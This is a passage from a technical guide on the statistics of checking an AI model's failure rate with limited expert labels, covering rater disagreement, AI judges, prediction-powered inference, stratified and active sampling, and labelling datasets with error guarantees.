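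Checkers can disagree without any of them being mistaken. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. If one qualified expert in five would call a given answer a failure, a panel of five has a 6% chance of rejecting it by majority vote. If a single objection is enough, the chance is 67%. More ratings would measure the split of opinion more precisely, but they can't determine which voting rule is right. The company has to choose one before checking starts, because the failure rate depends on it.

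In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied how many ratings it takes to compare two models when people legitimately disagree. They fitted a simulator to seven real datasets, including one of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Simulated model A drew its ratings from the same distribution as the human raters, so it matched them as well as any model could. Model B was the same except for added noise. They then varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to see when a significance test would detect that A was better.

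For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few. When Homan and colleagues scored models by their average distance from the mean human rating, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. They found that, on a fixed budget, it could be better to use fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings of each. For a measure that counts the items on which each model comes closer to the human mean, it was better to use more items with fewer ratings of each.

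These figures may be too low, because the simulation treats ratings of different items as independent, whereas a harsh rater is harsh on every item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by keeping groups of raters together with the batches of comments they rated. On the toxicity data, the smallest number of ratings that could separate two models by accuracy then rose from 500 to 2,500.

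Both results concern comparisons between models where the goal is to match the spread of opinion, so they don't mean that the company needs 25 experts per answer. If the company has a clear written definition of failure, it should spend its money on checking more answers and keep second opinions for flagged answers and unclear cases.

### When the model may be better than its checkers

If the model is more accurate than the experts, some of the "failures" they mark will be their own mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) shows how to establish that a model beats its human labellers without knowing any of the correct answers. The method applies to tasks where each item has one correct label from a fixed set, and it has two parts.

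How often human checkers agree limits how accurate they can be. Two checkers give the same label whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong, so they agree at least as often as both are right. If one checker being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The checkers' average accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement between pairs. For example, if pairs agree on 81% of items on average, the average checker is right at most 90% of the time.

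The other part gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The researchers combine the human labels, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the model agrees with the result. Some of that agreement is shared error. But suppose that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as to repeat the error. Then the items that only the model labels correctly at least offset the shared errors, so the model's true accuracy is no lower than its rate of agreement.

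Xu and colleagues applied this to 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had labelled each pair by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The rate at which pairs of labellers agreed implied that their average accuracy was at most about 87.9%. A language model called SemBERT agreed with the combined label 91.9% of the time. After allowing for sampling error, the researchers were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT was more accurate than the average labeller.

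Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on two simple tasks with known answers, in which people picked the most common colour or shape in an image. Both assumptions held there, but the second can fail when people share the same mistaken belief, especially if the model learned from those people's labels. Suppose most people give the same wrong answer to 15% of questions, and the model always gives the majority answer. It agrees with the combined label 100% of the time, so the method would estimate its accuracy at 100% when it is 85%. Xu and colleagues recommend obtaining some correct labels where possible to test the assumptions.

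Showing that a model beats the average labeller is also much weaker than showing that it meets a strict tolerance. SemBERT's floor of 91.9% allows a failure rate as high as 8.1%. When the combined human label is wrong and the model is right, the disagreement counts against the model, so human error limits how high the floor can go. To certify a failure rate of 0.1% this way, the company would need its model to agree with its experts' combined verdict on at least 99.9% of answers.

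## Can AI judges stretch a small number of human labels?

An AI judge is a model that labels another model's outputs in place of a person. It can read far more answers than any team of experts, but it makes mistakes, and systematic mistakes don't average out as it reads more. Suppose the company wants to know how often its answers have a common, minor fault, such as a missing source, and the true rate is 10%. If the judge catches 90% of the faulty answers but also flags 5% of the good ones, it will flag about 13.5% of all answers, whether it reads a hundred thousand or a million.

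Treating AI judges' verdicts as the truth can produce a wrong estimate with a narrow margin of error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had two AI judges predict which of two chatbots' answers people had preferred on Arena. They tested three pairs of chatbots, with 1,000 trials for each combination of judge and pair. In three of the six combinations, 90% confidence intervals built from the raw verdicts contained the true win rate 0% of the time.

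If the company instead relied only on its experts, 1,000 checks would leave a margin of error of 1.9 points. Prediction-powered inference combines the experts' small number of checks with the judge's many verdicts.

### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. For the company, it works like this:

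1. The judge labels a large random sample of *N* answers, and the company records the share it flags.
2. Experts check a separate random sample of *n* answers, and the judge labels those too.
3. On the small sample, the company subtracts the experts' failure rate from the judge's. The difference is an estimate of the judge's bias.
4. The company subtracts that bias from the judge's rate on the large sample.

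Suppose the judge flags 13,500 of 100,000 answers, or 13.5%. Among 1,000 other answers, the experts find 98 faults and the judge flags 133. The judge therefore overstates the fault rate by an estimated 3.5 points, and subtracting this from 13.5% gives a corrected estimate of 10.0%. At one cent per verdict, the judge adds about $1,000 to the experts' $50,000 cost.

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

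Var(judge) / *N* + Var(judge − expert) / *n*

The first part is tiny because *N* is large. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies from one answer to the next. A judge that scored every answer 0.1 too high would be badly biased, but one human label would be enough to correct it. In the example, the experts' labels have a variance of 0.09 and the differences have a variance of 0.054, so the margin of error falls from 1.9 points to 1.5.

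The method requires both samples to come from the same population, and the judge must not have learned from the labels used to correct it. The judge doesn't have to be accurate. In simulations, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used a deliberately crude predictor and found wider intervals, but they still contained the true value about 95% of the time. The experts do need to be right, because the method estimates the failure rate they would have found by reading everything, which leaves out any failures they habitually miss.

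With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than the judge's verdicts remove. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on *N* − judge's rate on *n*)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best λ is the covariance between the judge's and experts' labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, reduced slightly because *N* is finite. Here the best λ is about 0.65, which reduces the margin of error to 1.25 points. Experts alone would need about 2,230 checks to match that, so using the judge saves about $61,000.

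The best weight can never do worse than human labels alone, because λ = 0 is always an option. But the company has to estimate the weight from its labels, so this guarantee strictly holds only for large samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that with very few labels the method can do worse than ignoring the judge. Arawjo's software, evalstats, uses a version of the tuned method that adjusts the weight for small samples. It does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

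### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the benefit with a sample-efficiency factor, which is the variance of the human-only estimate divided by the variance of the combined one. A factor of two means that each human label does the work of two. They proved that the factor can be no higher than

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

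where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. (The previous sections used ρ for the correlation within clusters.) A correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of at most about two, and 0.9 gives at most 5.3. More judge verdicts cannot raise this ceiling. The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly sampled answers, and it applies to every unbiased estimator that treats the judge as a black box, so a cleverer formula of that kind wouldn't help.

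They also proved that *ρ*² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which limits the saving to a factor of two. Suppose a model fails on 1% of answers and the judge's verdict is wrong on 1%. The judge is most useful if it catches every failure and makes all its mistakes on good answers. Even then, half its flags are false alarms, so *ρ*² is 0.49 and the factor is 1.98.

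A judge that makes fewer mistakes can make human labels go further. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below one, the limit on how many times further they go becomes 2/ε. To make labels go ten times as far, the judge must make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. That is hard for a newly released model, which may be better than any available judge.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers. The best possible factor stayed below two, and was often much lower, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot answers, they replaced the experts with GPT-4. The factor came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it.

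They then had a judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give a probability instead of a yes or no. This raised the factor on MMLU, but the factor stayed below two when the judge evaluated Claude 3.5, a stronger model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but newer ones don't remove the limit, because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

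The limit assumes unlimited judge verdicts. With *n* human labels among *N* answers in total, Arawjo gives the effective number of labels as

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

If *ρ*² is 0.4, human labels on 30 of 300 answers are worth about as much as 47 human labels without a judge. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, where the effective number of human labels in simulations was 1.57 times the actual number on average and 1.36 times in the worst case. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if *ρ*² is below 0.2.

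Dorner and colleagues name several ways around the twofold limit. The most promising is to use judges for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Strong judges can also save more than half the labels when they evaluate weaker models, which companies often deploy because they are cheap. Another option, covered in the next section, is to replace uniform random sampling with a more careful choice of which examples humans check. But when Dorner and colleagues tested this by dividing questions into groups and sampling from each, a judge still rarely saved more than half the labels for the strongest models.

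### Why high agreement isn't enough

An AI judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to how many labels it can save, though developers often cite it to justify using the judge. Suppose 5% of answers are faulty and a judge flags 5% of answers at random. It agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time and gets the overall failure rate exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are faulty. The developer doesn't know that the judge's failure rate is unbiased, and estimating the bias takes as many labels as estimating the failure rate directly.

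High agreement can also hide a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 15 points. If it overstates one model and understates another, it could rank them wrongly even when their true scores are almost 30 points apart. The error can also systematically favour worse models. If every model under test is right wherever the judge is right, a better model shares fewer of the judge's mistakes, so it agrees with the judge less and scores lower. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the ten best models on that test, their ranking changed substantially.

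Arawjo gives an example in which relying on AI judges could have led to publishing a false finding. Six AI judges scored 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The averages agreed with trained human raters at a level conventionally called "substantial" (weighted kappa = 0.66). A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random choices of essays, and the corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

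### When failures are rare

The company's main concern is serious failures, which it wants to keep below 0.1% of answers. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the company has a better judge for this task, one that catches 90% of failures and flags only 1% of good answers. In a million answers, the judge catches 900 of the 1,000 failures and raises 9,990 false alarms. It flags 10,890 answers, or 1.089%, and only about 8% of them are serious failures.

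Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the squared correlation in terms of the judge's detection rate *d*, its false-alarm rate *f*, the true failure rate *p* and the share of answers flagged *q*:

*ρ*² = (*d* − *f*)² *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

= (0.89² × 0.001 × 0.999) / (0.01089 × 0.98911) ≈ 0.073

The sample-efficiency factor is at most 1/(1 − 0.073), or 1.08, so this judge stretches the human labels by at most about 8%. Estimating the failure rate to within 0.05 points would take about 13,900 expert checks instead of 15,000. That saves $55,000 out of $750,000, minus the cost of running the judge.

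The same judge would be very useful if failures were common:

| True failure rate | Agreement with experts | Share of flags that are real | *ρ*² | Highest sample-efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.1% | 91% | 0.80 | 4.98 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 48% | 0.42 | 1.73 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 8% | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.01 | 1.01 |

As failures become rarer, the judge agrees with the experts slightly more often but saves almost no expert labels. At a failure rate of 0.1%, each expert label would be worth only 10% more even if the judge caught every failure. To double the value of each label, the company would have to cut the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.07%.

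Tuning is essential in this case because the best weight for the judge is only about 0.08. With the original weight of one, false alarms would raise the variance to ten times that of the human labels alone, so the company would need ten times as many expert checks as it would without the judge.

The judge also doesn't tighten the bound from a clean sample. If the experts find no failures in 2,995 answers, their labels don't vary, so their covariance with the judge's labels is zero, and so is the estimated weight. The formula then fails in the same way as the normal approximation, so the company should use the exact bound instead. Finding a few failures doesn't fully solve the problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which combines machine predictions with adaptive labelling, reports intervals that missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events.

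### Modelling the judge's errors directly

Another approach is to estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates from the human labels, then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction from the previous section. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the corrected estimate has a higher variance than even untuned prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect. The correction divides by *d* − *f*, which is small when the judge is weak, so it magnifies errors. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned prediction-powered inference.

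Maximum likelihood does better. It finds the failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that make the full set of human and AI labels most probable. For pass-or-fail outcomes, Chen and colleagues showed that the large-sample variance of maximum likelihood equals that of tuned prediction-powered inference. Both methods assume that experts checked a random sample and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on checked and unchecked answers.

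On the Arena data, with one in ten votes used as human labels, both methods' 90% intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. The intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. The judges themselves helped only a little. With the error rates Chen and colleagues measured, the formula for *ρ*² implies that using the judges was equivalent to having 2% to 28% more human labels.

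*Noisy but Valid* uses the judge's error rates in a pass-or-fail certification test. If the tolerance is *t*, a model exactly at the limit should make the judge flag a share *f* + (*d* − *f*)*t* of answers. The company estimates *d* and *f* from human labels, calculates this share, and lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. The model passes if the judge flags less than the lowered figure. With plenty of judge verdicts and a reasonably large human sample, this test is more likely to pass a good model than human labels alone if

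(*d* − *f*)² *p*(1 − *p*) > *t*² *d*(1 − *d*)/*p* + (1 − *t*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*)

For missing sources, with a true rate of 10% and a tolerance of 12%, the left side is 0.065 and the right side is 0.054, so the judge helps a little. For serious failures, with a true rate of 0.05% and a tolerance of 0.1%, the left side is 0.0004 and the right side is 0.0101. The judge makes certification much harder in this case because the company has to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, a perfect model would need about 34,000 expert checks, costing $1.7 million, to have a 50% chance of passing, whereas with human labels alone it is certain to pass after 2,995.

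In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but prediction-powered methods usually did better still. *Noisy but Valid* describes its control of false certification as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. One of these is the number of failures in the human-labelled set, so the guarantee is weak when failures are rare. The paper notes that its normal approximations may also be imprecise in that case and suggests exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

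In the experiments, an ideal version of the test that was given the judge's error rates in advance also beat every practical method. This suggests that using some knowledge of those rates could save labels. Shen and colleagues do this in a limited way by restricting maximum likelihood to plausible values of *d* and *f*. They set the plausible ranges from the human labels, using 75% credible intervals (ranges with a 75% probability of containing the rate, given the data and a uniform prior). This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having about 10% more labels. When they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, the error fell by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

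If the assumed error rates are wrong, the estimate will be biased however much data the company collects. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, errors in the false-alarm rate matter most. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, the true false-alarm rate is 1.0%, and the company has a very large number of judge verdicts. If it fixes the false-alarm rate at 0.9%, it will estimate the failure rate at about 0.21%. If it fixes it at 1.1%, the estimate will fall to zero. The ranges that Shen and colleagues use are less rigid than a fixed value, but their theory covers only fixed values. In their tests, they measured the error of the estimates, not how often intervals contained the true value.

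A judge's error rates can also differ between models, so rates measured on one model may not be valid for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, Mistral Large, the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. With shared error rates, one biology comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. In a simulation where the judge's quality differed greatly between two models, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Tuned prediction-powered inference was more reliable because it used separate human labels for each model, but this means the company needs new expert checks for every model it evaluates.

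### When the intervals are too narrow

Prediction-powered intervals can also be unreliable when model failures are common, and one cause is the clustering described earlier. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied the tuned method to frames from broadcasts, where frames from the same broadcast resemble one another. Intervals that treated the frames as independent were a sixth to a third as wide as they should have been, and contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of runs. Allowing for the clusters raised that share to between 93% and 95% in every setting but one, which had few labelled clusters.

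Another cause is training the judge on the same labels used to correct it, which makes it appear more accurate on the labelled answers than it is elsewhere. When *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* simulated this with labels for 10% of items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Cross-fitting, which trains the judge on one part of the labels and measures its errors on another, largely fixed the problem. Arawjo warns of a similar effect when people revise a judge's instructions, even informally, after looking at its disagreements with human labels, and recommends keeping a separate set of labels for making those revisions.

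A small sample with no disagreements is also misleading. If the judge and the experts agree on all 30 answers they both label, the formula treats the judge as perfect, although by the rule of three the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the labelled set, one where the judge misses a failure and one where it raises a false alarm. These additions keep the estimated bias at zero but restore some uncertainty about it.

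## Which outputs should people check?

If one answer in a thousand fails and experts check answers at random, a judge that catches 90% of failures and flags 1% of good answers helps only as much as 8% more expert labels would. The judge is much more useful if the company also uses its flags to choose which answers the experts read. An expert has about a one in 12 chance of finding a failure in a flagged answer, compared with about one in 9,900 in an unflagged answer, but a random sample of 3,000 answers would include only about 33 flagged ones.

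### Dividing the checks between two groups

In stratified sampling, the company divides the answers into groups, checks a random sample from each, and weights each sample's failure rate by its group's share of all answers. Here the estimate is 0.01089 times the failure rate in the flagged sample plus 0.98911 times the rate in the unflagged sample. The estimate is unbiased for any split of the checks that is fixed in advance and includes some from each group, so the company can choose the split that gives the smallest margin of error.

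In 1934 Jerzy Neyman published the rule for how best to split checks among groups. According to *TS-Neyman* (2026), the number of checks in each group should be proportional to *N*×*S*, where *N* is the group's size and *S* is the standard deviation of its labels. For pass-or-fail labels, *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's failure rate. If all the answers in a group have the same label, *S* is zero, and a single check would establish the group's failure rate.

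| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 1.089% | 98.911% |
| Failure rate | 8.26% | 0.0101% |
| Spread | 0.275 | 0.010 |
| Share × spread | 0.00300 | 0.00994 |
| Share of checks | 23% | 77% |

With this split, the variance of the estimate is (0.00300 + 0.00994)²/*n*, or about 0.000168/*n*. A simple random sample has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999/*n*, or 0.000999/*n*, which is about six times as large. To estimate the failure rate to within 0.05 points, the company would need about 2,600 checks instead of 15,000. The checks would cost about $130,000 instead of $750,000, but running the judge on a million answers would add $10,000.

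Nearly all of the saving comes from the unequal split. If the company kept the two groups but checked each in proportion to its size, the gain would be equivalent to having only 8% more expert labels. This is the same ceiling as before, which applies when every answer has the same chance of being checked.

The split doesn't have to be exact. Dividing the checks equally between the groups would still cut the number needed by a factor of 4.6. But giving the unflagged group only 5% of the checks would make the variance twice that of a simple random sample, because most of the uncertainty is about that group.

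### Failures that the judge misses

Of the 2,600 checks, about 2,000 go to unflagged answers, which contain 0.2 failures on average. In about 82% of samples, the experts would find no failures among these answers, and the company would estimate a failure rate of around 0.09%, as if the judge had caught every failure. In most of the other samples, they would find one, which would add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate. These errors average out over many samples, but the company draws only one. If that sample has no unflagged failures, the usual formula gives zero uncertainty about missed failures.

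An upper bound needs far more checks. Two thousand clean checks of unflagged answers show only that their failure rate is below 0.15%, which is looser than the company's 0.1% limit. Certifying that limit still takes at least about 3,000 clean checks of unflagged answers, so the judge doesn't reduce the number of checks needed.

To show that fewer than 0.01% of unflagged answers are failures, the company would need about 30,000 clean checks, which would cost $1.5 million. It would probably not get a clean sample with this judge, because the true failure rate among unflagged answers is just over 0.01% and the experts would find three failures on average. Even if every check were clean, the judge could still be missing nearly 100 failures a day.

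Expert checks of unflagged answers are the company's only direct evidence of what the judge misses in real traffic, though they are an obvious target for cost-cutting because they almost always come back clean. If the model develops a new fault that the judge can't recognise, the number of flags won't rise, and only an expert reading unflagged answers can discover it.

Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for evidence. In a US case published by FindLaw, a January 2023 order required a company called Deal Genius to do "elusion testing", which meant reviewing a sample of the documents its search terms had not matched to check for relevant ones.

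### Choosing a split before the results are in

Neyman's rule depends on the spread within each group, which the company doesn't know before checking. The company could infer it from the judge's stated uncertainty. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on datasets that people had already labelled in full, revealing a label only when a method selected that item. One dataset contained 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, labelled by whether the cited evidence supported the answer.

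One study sorted each system's answers into ten groups by an AI score. Checking each group in proportion to its size reduced the squared error by almost two-thirds for one system, compared with random sampling. The study then moved checks towards the groups where the AI's scores implied more uncertainty. Compared with the proportional split, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% in the worst case. There, the AI's scores implied almost no uncertainty about the highest-scoring group, so that group received five checks instead of 25, although people had rejected 23% of the answers in it.

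Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional checks within score groups, which is good advice for faults as common as the ones they studied. For the company's serious failures, the spreads in the two groups differ by a factor of 27 and a proportional split gains almost nothing. An unequal split is therefore worth the risk if the unflagged group keeps a large share of the checks.

Another option is to estimate the spreads from a small pilot sample. If a pilot of unflagged answers contains no errors, its estimated spread is zero, and Neyman's rule would give that group no further checks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by adding half a correct answer and half an incorrect one to each group's pilot of ten. A pilot with no errors then has an estimated spread of about 0.21.

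That is safe, but it is 20 times the true spread of the company's unflagged group. If the flagged pilot contained one failure, the company would give flagged answers less than 2% of the remaining checks, and the saving would shrink from sixfold to about 1.7-fold. A pilot has to be large to measure the spread of a group where failures are very rare.

*TS-Neyman* goes further and updates the split as labels arrive. Adaptive methods like this complicate the statistics because early results affect how many labels each group gets. Liu and colleagues let pilot results influence the split, then averaged all the labels in each group. Under one of the more accurate rules, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

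### Giving each answer its own chance of a check

Active sampling extends the idea from groups to single answers. The company gives each answer a probability π of a check, which is higher where a check should be more informative, and then divides each label by its probability:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of 1/π over the failures that experts find

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias from checking suspicious answers more often, as long as every answer has some chance of being checked. If an expert checks an answer that had a one in 20 chance of being selected, it counts as 20 answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform-safety system that uses a machine-learning model to help sample content and a language model to label it. The system produces daily estimates with confidence intervals.

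When the company spreads its 2,600 checks over a million answers, each flagged answer has a 5.5% chance of being checked and counts as 18 answers. Each unflagged answer has a 0.2% chance and counts as 500. These weights also magnify the experts' mistakes. If experts wrongly mark 1% of good answers as failures, they will report about 20 false failures among the 2,000 unflagged answers they check. Each would count as 500 failures, which would raise the estimated failure rate to about 1%, ten times the true rate. A second review of every reported failure is even more important here than in a simple random sample.

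The company can also combine these weights with prediction-powered inference by dividing each difference between an expert's label and the judge's by π. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the best rule for this estimator, which is to make the chance of checking an answer proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that answer.

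### Cost-optimal checking rates

The company also has to decide how many answers to run the judge on. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives two rules for getting the most accurate estimate from a given budget. In both, *c* is the cost of a judge's verdict divided by the cost of an expert check, *v* is the variance of the experts' labels, and *e* is the judge's mean squared error.

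One rule gives every answer the same chance of a check:

π = √(*c* × *e* / (*v* − *e*))

Experts should check more often when the judge is expensive or inaccurate. If *e* is close to or greater than *v*, the company should drop the judge and have experts check every answer it samples.

For missing sources, the common fault from the previous section, the judge's verdict costs one cent and an expert's check costs $50, so *c* is 0.0002. The judge is wrong on 5.5% of answers, so *e* is 0.055, and *v* is 0.09. The rule gives a checking rate of 1.8%, or one answer in 56. With $50,000, the judge would read about 56,000 answers and the experts about 990. The variance would be 37.5% lower than if the company spent it all on experts.

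For serious failures, *e* is about 0.0101 and *v* is about 0.0010, so the company should ignore the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. But converting them into probabilities of failure (8.3% for a flagged answer and 0.01% for an unflagged one) brings *e* just below *v*, and the fixed rule then saves about 7%.

The other rule lets the chance of a check depend on the answer:

π(*x*) = √(*c* / (*v* − *e*)) × √*u*(*x*)

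Here *u*(*x*) is the judge's expected squared error on answers like *x*. If the formula gives some answers a probability above one, experts check every answer above an uncertainty threshold, and a numerical search finds the best threshold and multiplier. With the converted verdicts, experts should check 45% of flagged answers and 1.7% of unflagged ones. The ratio is 27 to one, as under Neyman's rule, but the judge reads about 122,000 answers instead of a million. The company would still need about 2,600 expert checks, and the total cost would be about $131,000.

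These calculations assume the company already knows how often the model fails and how often the judge is wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested two ways to estimate such quantities. One was to transfer them from related data. They used settings learned from comparisons between other models to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on questions from Arena. The input-dependent rule reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed when using only the expensive rater. It needed about 50% on a subset of only the cases where the cheap judge was most or least certain. The expensive rater in this test was a larger AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the result doesn't directly measure savings in human labels.

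The other approach was to have the expensive rater label the first 200 examples and estimate everything from those. Both rules still beat the expensive rater alone, though by a smaller margin, including on a question-answering dataset with human labels. Starting from so few labels is a severe problem when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 200 answers have only an 18% chance of containing a failure. If they contain none, the estimate of *v* is zero and the formulas are useless. The company could transfer settings from an earlier model, but Fiedler's biology tests showed that a judge's error rates can change sharply from one model to another.

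### When active sampling doesn't help

The input-dependent rule is no better than the fixed one if the judge is equally error-prone on every kind of answer, because there is no reason to check some answers more often. In the question-answering test, the input-dependent rule was only slightly better. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise finds that varying the checking rate between groups saves most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others. The gain also shrinks as the judge's price approaches the expert's.

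The company also needs to know where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating this, called Confidence-Driven Inference. A language model labels each text and gives an estimate of how likely the label is to be right. As people label a selection of the texts, a second model is trained to predict the first model's errors from those estimates, and these predictions determine which texts people are most likely to label next.

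The method reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each of three settings: politeness in online requests, stance on global warming, and political bias in news articles. In one politeness task, it made a set of human labels as informative as a set 30% larger. Using the AI's labels with uniform sampling and no tuning made the human labels only as informative as a set 17% smaller. Confidence intervals based on the AI's labels alone contained the value computed from the full data only 52% of the time, against a target of 90%.

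Gligorić and colleagues also tune the weight of the AI's labels, as PPI++ does. This protects the estimate from wrong labels, but it doesn't correct a bad choice of which texts to check. If the AI is confidently wrong about a text, people are unlikely to check it, and when they do, the text's large weight can shift the estimate a lot.

Li and colleagues found this problem in survey data on a presidential candidate's approval rating. With a poorly trained predictor, active sampling was less accurate than uniform sampling. They address it by blending the two sets of checking probabilities, using an estimate of how good the uncertainty scores are. In large samples, the best blend is at least as accurate as either method alone. Blending can also preserve most of the saving. If the company averaged Neyman's split with a proportional one, its saving would fall only from sixfold to about 5.4-fold.

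But simple stratification can be hard to improve on. On the 19 question-answering systems, Liu and colleagues found that an adaptation of this robust method had a lower error than its uniform version for 18 systems, but a lower error than checks allocated proportionally across ten score groups for only four. It also exceeded the planned number of labels in about 48% of runs, because the budget limited only the expected number.

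In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that weighting answers individually did worse than uniform sampling on four benchmarks, so they dropped those weights. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied. They then divided the checks among the groups by Neyman's rule, after adding 0.75 to each group's estimated spread. Because that spread can't exceed 0.5, no group's checking rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's. Even with this limit, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision.

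### Labelling a whole dataset with an error guarantee

Sometimes the company needs a correct label for every answer, for example to build a test set. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method that uses AI labels where the AI is confident and expert labels elsewhere, and limits the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset. With a 5% limit, it works like this:

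1. The AI labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample. For each possible cutoff, the company calculates a 95% upper bound on the AI's errors below it, as a share of the whole dataset.
3. The company finds the lowest cutoff at which this bound exceeds 5%.
4. Experts label every item at or above that cutoff, and the AI's labels stand for the others.

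The company doesn't need to correct for trying many cutoffs. Raising the cutoff can't reduce the number of AI errors, so the procedure can break the 5% limit only if the bound is too low at the first cutoff where the true error exceeds 5%.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text datasets, where GPT-4o's labels alone were wrong 19% to 38% of the time. With a 5% limit on wrong labels, the method saved between 14% and 28% of the expert labels. On ImageNet, a large image collection, it saved 60%. A fixed rule of accepting the AI's label whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10% was unreliable and left 10.1% of labels wrong on the global-warming dataset. Choosing the better of two AI models for each news article raised the saving on the political-bias data from 14% to 42%.

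*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two cutoffs to divide the work among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and people. On one set of mathematics problems, this kept the error below 5% and cost 78.5% less than having people label everything.

A limit on total errors is useful for common faults such as missing sources, but much less useful for rare ones. If 0.1% of answers are serious failures, the company could label every answer "acceptable" and be wrong on only 0.1% of them. To make the guarantee meaningful, it would have to set the limit well below the failure rate. With a limit of 0.01%, it would again need about 30,000 random checks without an error before it could accept the AI's labels for the whole dataset.

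### Hand-picked and adversarial examples

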